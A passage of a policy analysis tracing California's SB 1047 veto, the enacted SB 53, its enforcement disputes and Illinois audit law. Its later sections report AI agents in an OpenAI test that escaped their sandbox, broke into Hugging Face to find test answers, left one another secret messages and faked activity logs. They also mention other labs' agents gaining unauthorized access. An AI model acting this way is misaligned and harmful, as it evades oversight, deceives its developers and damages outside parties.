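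After these concessions, Newsom disagreed with the bill's authors only about its design, but he named no amendment that would have satisfied him. Crouse (2024), in *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, reports that he announced other measures the same day, including more work by the state's emergency services office on AI threats and a group of experts to advise on guardrails. She also notes that companies could set up their own AI governance "as desired". Safety work on the largest models thus remained up to the companies, although Newsom had said that safety protocols were necessary and the groups most worried about catastrophe had asked him for a law.

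### Pressure from members of Congress

On 15 August, while SB 1047 was still in the Assembly, eight California Democrats in the U.S. House asked Newsom to veto it. They were Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Luis Correa. They admitted that it was "somewhat unusual" for members of Congress to comment on a state bill, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, but said this one offered "very little public safety benefit" for the risk to the state's economy.

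Two days earlier, Khanna had issued his own statement, reprinted in Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*. He agreed that AI needed legislation but thought SB 1047 would be ineffective and would punish individual entrepreneurs. He preferred labels on AI-generated products, stronger privacy rules and antitrust measures. These are all outside rules, but none would require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities.

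The former House speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco, also came out against the bill on 16 August. She called it "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and "more harmful than helpful", as Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reports. In her statement, copied in Longterm Wiki's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*, she recommended the views of Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor who opposed the bill. Newsom later chose Li for his expert group.

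On 19 August, after the last major amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo wrote to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the Assembly. Their letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats also published, welcomed the bill's new public reporting requirements but still asked the Assembly to reject it. They argued that a California law could not stop someone in another state from publishing a dangerous model online, and that federal controls on the physical tools for making weapons would work better. Such controls might well do more against bioweapons than a duty on AI developers, but they would do nothing against cyberattacks, which need no special materials.

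Wiener had answered some of these objections on 11 August. He responded to the charge that SB 1047 neglected present harms by saying that the legislature was still considering about 30 AI bills, including ones on deepfakes and discrimination, and that several of the companies fighting SB 1047 opposed some or all of those too. He also disputed Lofgren's claim that the bill was moving quickly, arguing that he had published an outline in September 2023. After Pelosi's statement, Gandhi wrote in *Setting the Record Straight*, on behalf of the bill's sponsor Encode Justice, that it was surprising to see members of a Congress "mired in gridlock" obstruct a state.

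Those who feared catastrophe were thus asking California to impose duties on AI developers, while those who regarded it as hypothetical opposed the duties. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of dangerous AI leads people to leave safety to the companies. But the members also wanted Congress to regulate AI, so they were not simply defending self-regulation.

### Reactions to the veto

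The legislature could have overridden Newsom's veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The final text had received 30 votes in the Senate, which was more than enough, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of the 54 required.

Senator Scott Wiener responded in a release from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He complained that Newsom thought the bill both went too far and did not go far enough. A law can cover more models and also impose fewer requirements on harmless ones, but Newsom would have needed a quite different bill to get both. Wiener called it "patently absurd" to imply that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis, and said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to change the text. He did see one benefit in the fight, since the large AI companies had to be specific about the protections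 they could offer.

The sponsors were blunter. Calvin, of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" with public safety in the same release. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the veto on "the enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". Accountable Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns against large technology companies, called the veto "a massive giveaway" to them, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

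Among those who welcomed the veto, Pelosi thanked Newsom for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech — to dominate", Axios reports. SB 1047 put no safety duties on developers whose spending fell below its thresholds, so her argument works only if large companies would have stopped releasing the open-weight models that small ones use. Lofgren repeated that rules should rest on empirical data and that Washington should make them (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Newsom had agreed with only the first point. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, then asked the members of Congress who had sought the veto to pass the parts of SB 1047 they had praised, beginning with whistleblower protections (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

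Jennifer Barrera, president of the California Chamber of Commerce, said in a statement that efforts to promote AI safety were "critical" but that SB 1047 would have stifled innovation. For 2025, she asked for consistent definitions, conformity with national standards, advice from computer scientists and better enforcement against uses of AI that were already illegal. She did not address Newsom's point that smaller models might be equally dangerous.

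### What is known about his motives

Newsom said little in public about SB 1047 before September, as was usual for him with pending legislation. At the technology conference Dreamforce that month, he said he wanted regulation that "supports risk-taking, but not recklessness" and that the bill had "created its own weather system". The Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* quotes an interview in which he described SB 1047 as a rare bill on which the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive that person had been. This suggests that he was undecided, or wanted to appear so, and that private conversations mattered, though we can't tell from the remark who called or what they said.

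The lobbying is better documented than its effect on the veto. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying the legislature, the governor's office and state agencies in the first half of 2024. That sum covered dozens of policies besides SB 1047, and the period ended two months before the bill passed. *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece in the newsletter Transformer, says that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom's, as a lobbyist, and that Ron Conway, a Democratic donor with stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. It concludes that Newsom did not want to alienate powerful people because he hoped to run for president. If its facts are right, opponents had access to Newsom, but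 its account of why he gave in is inference.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that observers saw lobbying and opposition from California's members of Congress as key factors in the veto. Newsom's message offers some support for the role of congressional opposition, because it shares the phrase "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety" with Lofgren's letter of 7 August. This could be a coincidence, but someone who worked on the message had probably read her letter or one like it. The shared wording doesn't show that she persuaded Newsom, since he might already have decided on a veto when the phrase was borrowed.

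Other evidence suggests that Newsom was not simply doing what the companies wanted. He signed laws requiring developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data and to watermark AI-generated content, and he rejected the claim that only the federal government should act. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, was unimpressed by those laws and said he had "listened to the Metas, Googles, and OpenAIs of the world". The laws he signed were less threatening to a large developer than SB 1047, which would have imposed a duty of care and let the attorney general sue. Newsom may have believed every reason he gave for the veto but found it easier to act on them because his allies and donors wanted the same result.

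## What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three people to advise the state on guardrails: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college. Their working group published a draft in March 2025 and a final report on 17 June. SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto.

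### The working group's report

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify", meaning that companies should publish more about their models and outsiders should be able to check what they publish. Reviewers of the draft came from both sides of the 2024 fight over SB 1047. They included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had written to Newsom in defense of the bill, and Arvind Narayanan, whose work EFF had used to argue against an early version.

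Lofgren had complained in 2024 that little science linked advanced models to mass casualties, and Newsom had asked his experts for an "empirical trajectory analysis". The group wrote that a state could act on forecasts, and that policy should rest on modeling, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, as well as on observed harms. It compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and cancer, and energy companies, whose internal simulations predicted serious future harm. In both cases the firms with the best information had a reason to keep it to themselves.

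They were less sure about computing power as a measure of danger. They thought it might work best as an easy first filter to find developers who deserve a closer look, roughly how SB 1047 had used it. They also wanted lawmakers to be able to change the measure as well as the threshold.

The group recommended assessments by independent outsiders, with legal protection for the researchers who carry them out, because it did not think disclosure was enough. A developer can disclose only what it knows, and the group argued that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of such a new technology. None of its eight principles calls for a duty of care, a ban on dangerous releases or new liability.

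### How the bill grew, and then shrank

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, months before the working group's final report. At first it protected whistleblowers and revived CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047. The Senate passed it on 28 May by 37 votes to 0. On 8 July, three weeks after the report, Wiener added requirements for safety protocols, public reports on new models and incident reporting.

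The Assembly's privacy committee wanted more. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July, the staff compared self-assessment by AI companies to letting students grade their own exams. Wiener agreed to several amendments that would have restored parts of SB 1047 in a weaker form:

- yearly independent audits from 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow;
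- a requirement that developers disclose whether they could shut down their own models, without having to be able to;
- a report to the attorney general the first time a model crossed one of its developer's own danger thresholds;
- penalties of up to $10 million for repeated, knowing violations that put lives at risk.

The version of 5 September, which became law, contained none of these. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), written for the final Senate vote, does not explain why. It gives the Assembly vote on 12 September as 45 to 7, probably an early count. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). In May no senator had voted against the bill and only three had not voted, so at least five of the eight opponents must have supported the earlier whistleblower version. The Senate was about as divided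 over this milder law as over SB 1047, which it had sent to Newsom by 30 votes to 9.

### Who has to comply

SB 53 defines two groups of companies, according to the statute text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a page in a database of AI laws. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the important duties apply only to large frontier developers.

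SB 53 kept the operation count from SB 1047 but dropped the requirement that training cost more than $100 million. A model above the count therefore stays covered however cheap computing becomes. SB 53 also counts later training together with the main run, a question SB 1047 had left open, so a model trained with 8×10^25 operations and then 4×10^25 more would be covered.

SB 53's revenue threshold also leaves a gap for well-funded companies with little revenue. Suppose a start-up raises $2 billion from investors and trains a model with 3×10^26 operations, but has no revenue yet. SB 1047 would have applied to it in full. Under SB 53 it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it needs no safety framework. It would have to report serious incidents, but the state could not fine it under the civil penalties clause if it failed to, because that clause covers only large developers. A young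 company with an expensive model and little revenue is also the kind least able to pay for the damage from a disaster.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. SB 53 still leaves out small models, and its main duties apply only to companies with high revenue. The California Chamber of Commerce quoted his veto message against the new bill in July, and it had a point. Newsom may have cared less about who was covered once the duties were lighter. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models might need further legislation.

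The July text would have let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The Chamber objected that the office lacked technical expertise. Under the final law, the Department of Technology must recommend changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can make them. The working group had wanted rules that could adapt, but a legislature seems unlikely to revise a statute as quickly as AI changes.

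### A narrower list of catastrophes, with loss of control added

SB 53 replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. SB 1047 set its damage threshold at $500 million and did not specify how many deaths counted as "mass casualties".

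The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 covers less misuse than the vetoed SB 1047 but deals more directly with misalignment. It added an item on evading control, the danger that most worries people who study misaligned AI. It also narrowed the item on cyberattacks, which in SB 1047 had included attacks by people using a model's precise instructions. If a criminal directs every step of an attack on a power grid and a model writes the code, the attack would probably not count under SB 53, because a human is overseeing it. The July text of SB 53 had covered models that "assist in" cyberattacks,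 and the Chamber had complained that ordinary software can do that too.

### The framework and the reports

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", the successor to SB 1047's safety and security protocol. It has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model is dangerous, and the safeguards it applies when a model crosses them;
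- its review of those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- its use of outside assessors;
- its protection of unreleased models against theft;
- its handling of risks from internal use, including a model that gets around the company's own oversight.

SB 1047 would have required developers to have a protocol that, if it worked, would satisfy a duty of reasonable care. SB 53 sets no such standard. A company that describes a weak approach to each subject and follows it would seem to comply, while one that strengthens its framework and then ignores it breaks the law. This gives companies a legal reason to promise less, although their customers, staff and rivals can read the frameworks and compare them.

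The company must review the framework at least once a year. It can weaken its promises, but within 30 days of any material change it must publish the new version and a justification. SB 1047 would have required it to publish the new version but not to justify the change.

Any frontier developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses, languages and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in a system card, the document that many companies already publish with a new model. The July text would also have required companies to explain why they had decided to release the model.

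The law covers models that a company has not released. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The July version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but the final law keeps the summaries confidential and exempts them from the state's public records law.

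SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they are following their framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Saunders and Kokotajlo had asked in 2024 for consequences when a company's misleading statements led to harm, and SB 53 lets the state act against a large developer before any harm occurs.

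### Incidents and whistleblowers

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary that leaves out names.

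The definition of a reportable theft matters more than the reporting deadline. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's parameters if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, a developer must report the theft only if it leads to death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's most capable model, the company would not have to tell the state unless one of those harms followed. The July text had covered all unauthorized access to a model's parameters.

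Loss of control also counts only if it kills or injures someone or causes a catastrophe, which could be more than $1 billion of property damage with nobody hurt. The only item that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

In the earlier example, a model escapes from a test environment, hurts nobody and leaves its developer with an embarrassing repair. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the escape had raised the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 requires a report only if the model also deceived the company in the way just described. Otherwise, the company might mention the escape in its next confidential summary, if it assessed the danger at all.

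SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law, or that it poses a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. That danger may come from any general-purpose model the company makes, including one trained with fewer operations than the law's threshold for frontier models. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who complained and give directors quarterly reports.

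SB 1047 would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. SB 53 does not, so an outside specialist who tests whether a model can help make bioweapons lacks that protection. A software engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety has only California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 gives the employees it covers strong protection in court. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her without the report. If she wins, she can also recover her lawyer's fees.

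### CalCompute and local laws

SB 53 kept CalCompute almost unchanged. A consortium of 14 people from universities, unions and public interest groups, along with technical experts, is to design a public computing cluster, preferably within the University of California. Its plan is due by 1 January 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The Government Operations Agency, which would host the consortium, estimated that the planning alone would cost $2.5 million.

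SB 53 also overrides any city or county rule adopted on or after 1 January 2025 that governs how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. SB 1047 did not override local rules. Companies that had complained about a patchwork of state laws at least gained uniform rules within California.

### The two texts side by side

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
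| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harms | None, though the findings mention "due care" |
| Release ban | No release if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | None |
| Shutdown | Developers had to be able to stop their training and their own copies | None |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None, but the framework must describe the use of outside assessors |
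| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| State body | New nine-member Board of Frontier Models | No new regulator; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors and unpaid advisers working on critical risks | Employees responsible for safety incident risk |
| Highest penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent, only after harm or imminent danger | $1 million per violation, with no harm needed |
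| Computing providers | Identity checks and the ability to cut customers off | None |

The duties SB 53 kept are mainly to write, publish, report and tell the truth. The Future of Privacy Forum's guide to the law, *California's SB 53*, also describes its obligations as disclosure and transparency requirements. SB 53 dropped the duties that would have let a court or an auditor judge whether a company had been careful enough.

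Outside assessment was central to the working group's advice. One of its principles lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as key tools for transparency. The legislature copied that sentence into SB 53's findings almost word for word but left out third-party evaluations.

SB 53's duties add to existing law, so someone injured by an AI system can still sue for negligence. A published framework might help such a plaintiff, since it records what the company thought it should do. But SB 53 does not settle the hard question of when a developer is responsible for what a stranger does with its model, which SB 1047 would have settled for suits by the state.

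### What the same breach would cost

Both bills require a company to follow its own safety plan, so one can compare the penalties a large developer would face under each for ignoring its plan.

| Breach of the company's own plan | Most the state could fine under SB 1047 | Most it can fine under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is hurt or in imminent danger | Nothing | $1 million |
| First harmful breach, model with $100 million of computing | $10 million | $1 million |
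| First harmful breach, model with $500 million of computing | $50 million | $1 million |
| Later harmful breach, model with $500 million of computing | $150 million | $1 million |

SB 53 is stricter in the first row and much weaker in the others. The state can fine a company that ignores its own framework even if no harm results, which the August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 had ruled out. But a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company that can owe it, and 0.005 percent for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Such a company could save money by skipping an expensive safeguard and paying the fine.

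Courts might raise the total penalty by counting many violations, since the law does not define what counts as a single violation. The penalty must also depend on the severity of the violation, so a late report would probably cost far less than the maximum. The threat to the company's reputation may matter more. A lawsuit by the attorney general would show customers and investors that the company had not kept its word, but the state can sue only if it finds out about the violation.

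SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general seek damages, punitive damages and court orders, but SB 53 gives the state only the civil penalty.

### Anthropic's requests, a year later

The 2024 legislature refused five of Anthropic's requests outright. SB 53 met four of them, at least in substance. It does not require computing providers to check customers' identities. It adopted the 15-day deadline, though with the 24-hour exception. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity and has no catch-all category of harm. It also lets the company decide what its framework says, although it lists the subjects the framework must cover.

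The legislature did not accept Anthropic's fifth request, which was to protect only whistleblowers who report false statements about a safety plan or failures to follow it. Employees are still protected when they report a catastrophic danger, even if no plan has been broken. But Anthropic had also asked lawmakers to remove duties involving contractors. They removed only some of these in 2024, and SB 53 has none.

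SB 53's enforcement clause is also close to what Anthropic had proposed for action before a disaster. Like Anthropic's proposal, it penalizes large developers that fail to publish or follow their plans or that lie about them. Unlike the proposal, it also covers failures to report incidents and does not cover imminent catastrophic risk.

Anthropic had wanted companies to be free to write their own plans but liable if a weak plan contributed to a catastrophe. SB 53 gave them that freedom but left out the liability, an important concession that Anthropic had not requested.

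### Supporters and opponents in 2025

The Senate's floor analysis lists 48 supporters of SB 53 as of 9 September. They include the bill's three sponsors, two of which had also sponsored SB 1047. The others include the state's labor federation, the California Democratic Party, the University of California, Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo leads. The Future of Life Institute also supported SB 53, although the bill did not require the independent audits that the institute had asked for in its 2024 letters.

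Most of the coalition made modest claims for the bill. In a joint letter with technology equity groups, the Secure AI Project, the new sponsor, told legislators that the bill's requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". It noted that companies were managing serious risks without any duty to tell the public how, and presented each part of SB 53 as a working group recommendation. A critic of in-house remedies could cite this letter in support. But after the veto, a bill that followed the governor's own experts was also the one he would find hardest to reject.

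The floor analysis lists eight opponents, all business groups, among them the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta. It does not list Google, Meta, OpenAI or Andreessen Horowitz on either side. Their absence is weak evidence that they were neutral, since a company can leave objections to its trade association, and the 2024 list also omitted Meta in the month Meta wrote against SB 1047.

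Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, while repeating that it would prefer a federal law. OpenAI neither endorsed the bill nor fought it as it had fought SB 1047. In August it asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they followed a federal safety agreement or the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The final law allows a substitute only for incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as California's, and a company may then follow those instead. Companies cannot substitute European rules, or use federal rules to replace the framework that SB 53 requires.

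Chamber of Progress, which had compared SB 1047 to *Blade Runner*, objected to SB 53's "arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold". The July version of SB 53 had no such threshold, but SB 1047 did, so the group may have reused part of an old letter.

### Had the companies changed, or the bill?

By 2025, the legislature found, the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, so a law requiring one would add little burden. The companies were also reporting dangers in their own products. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes Google's statement that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. After publishing these statements, the companies would have had difficulty dismissing a safety law as science fiction.

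But most of the evidence suggests that the main change was in the bill. Anthropic's position barely moved, since the text it supported gave it nearly everything it had asked for in July 2024. The California Chamber of Commerce had said in August 2024 that no clarification could fix SB 1047. In July 2025 it opposed SB 53 unless amended, but said it expected that amendments could solve the problems and thanked Wiener for focusing on transparency "compared to SB 1047". Its objections to measuring danger by size had not changed.

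Much of what the Chamber asked for in that letter is in the final text. The law lets developers use existing system cards, excludes contractors from its whistleblower chapter, and drops earlier provisions that let the attorney general redefine its scope and required "specific detail" about safety practices. But it still focuses on large developers, which was the Chamber's main objection, and does not give companies the 60 days the Chamber wanted for correcting violations. The Chamber was still listed as an opponent four days after the September amendments, though that may have been too soon for it to reconsider.

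OpenAI is the harder case. In 2024 it objected to any state regulation of frontier safety, and that objection also applied to SB 53. By asking for a federal route to compliance, it accepted that California would have a law and tried to shape it. Its position had changed, though by then the proposed law would cost a company of its size very little.

The July amendments were a small test of how far industry had moved, because companies that had come to accept outside checks could easily have lived with a yearly audit starting in 2030 and a duty to disclose whether they had an off switch. Both provisions were gone by September. This does not prove that the companies removed them, since the state's own costs or the governor's wishes could have been the reason. But in 2025 large developers could support the bill without accepting an auditor, a court's view of reasonable care or a ban on release,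 the parts of SB 1047 that took decisions out of a company's hands.

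## Enforcing SB 53 and the later fight over audits and federal law

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It lets a large developer write its own safety framework and lets the state fine the company for not following it. Within six weeks, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its framework.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards for such models, meant to stop an AI from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model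 without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. The company admitted the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

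Nathan Calvin, who had defended SB 1047 for one of its sponsors and is now general counsel of Encode, read the documents and found them unambiguous. OpenAI may always have intended its reading of the rule, but it explained that reading in the same release that relied on it. Under SB 53, a company can argue that a clarification is not a material change and that it made its statements in good faith. Vague promises are therefore harder to enforce than precise ones, and each company decides how precisely to word its own.

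The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no fine under SB 53 has become public since. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, found the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The disputed safeguards were the in-house kind that critics of alignment have in mind, but Johnston's group wanted the state to enforce them.

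### What outsiders can see

It is hard to tell how well other companies comply. Anthropic published a compliance framework for the law in December 2025. But at a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Part of the reason is that the public cannot obtain companies' incident reports through records requests, though the governor and legislators may see them, possibly with redactions (CalMatters, 2025). According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex came about in much this way, because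 the Midas Project could compare two documents that OpenAI had published. It could not have made that comparison for a model that OpenAI used only internally.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November by lead writer Scott Singer and several co-authors, was more sympathetic. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, in which companies design their own precautions and officials check the companies' claims. But it treats some basic matters as undecided, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how the state should sort incident reports. It also says California must make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Singer and his co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar worked on the expert report that shaped the law. Since then, Cuéllar has joined Anthropic,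 and Michael Chen, another co-author, has joined the state office that receives the companies' reports.

### Why the Hugging Face attack did not have to be reported

The July attack on Hugging Face was the first serious test of the law's reporting duty. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them. It kept the models in an isolated environment connected to the outside only through an internal service that fetched software. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

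Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to KQED, this was because nobody had been killed or injured and there had been no catastrophe, and because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

The exclusion for tests is less clear than the harm threshold. A company must report a model's dangerous deception even if nobody is hurt, unless the deception happened in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking, which is different from deceiving OpenAI. METR, the evaluation group that examined the attack, later reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. Someone could therefore reasonably argue that OpenAI had to report the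 incident. Snow spoke about two weeks before METR published its findings. His office has since told Mission Local only that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, so news reports were not the government's only source of information about the attack. But much of what the public knows comes from investigators OpenAI chose to let in. METR and Redwood Research could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own agents had gained unauthorized access to outside systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reports that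 SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

State Senator Scott Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right about the reporting duty, which extended to harmless incidents in tests, though OpenAI could have disputed how much this one had raised the risk of a critical harm. The bill might also have allowed a larger fine, since it counted theft as harm and the agents had used stolen credentials. But the state would have had to prove OpenAI had breached a duty. The bill's audit requirement is weaker support for his view, because developers would have had until the end of 2026 to complete the first audit, so there might not have been one before July.

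Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they had no regrets. Khanna blames the attack on reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and wants a federal institute to regulate the method.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after serving the company with an investigative subpoena in September. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta also accuses the company of missing or ignoring signs that its agents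 had escaped, while assuring the public that it ran its tests under strict controls.

The suit relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bars unfair and fraudulent business practices. Reports of the suit do not make clear whether Bonta also alleges a breach of SB 53. The older laws have an advantage for him because SB 53 offers only a civil penalty. He is seeking compensation and a court order against the practices he objects to, according to *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, an article in the Russian trade outlet Sostav. The article also reports that a few days earlier Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to make them suspend further AI development.

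Bonta said that accounts of the attack had evoked "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok", but that the attack was the predictable result of a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. The lawsuit may partly reassure critics who fear that such language shifts blame from the vendor, though Bonta evidently thought the language needed an answer. He also noted in the complaint that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which makes it harder for the company to call this one unforeseeable.

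OpenAI's reply is closer to what the critics predict. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that the company took misalignment seriously. This presents the attack as a technical problem shared by the whole industry and does not address whether OpenAI was careless in setting up its test, which the court has yet to decide. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's claim that the attack was one of 80 known incidents.

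### Compulsory audits return in other states

In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Wiener predicted that audits could return in California under its next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Illinois acted before California with SB 315, which is modeled on the California and New York laws and adds a yearly independent audit for the largest developers. The House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, as CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

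OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill throughout. The bill passed before the attack on Hugging Face, so embarrassment over the attack cannot explain OpenAI's support. The nonprofit Secure AI, which wants stronger AI regulation, backed the audits. TechNet, a trade association of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Lawmakers kept the audits but delayed them from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out suits by private citizens. They also clarified who could be an auditor and how companies could protect confidential information, partly to satisfy Anthropic. The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation, three times California's maximum.

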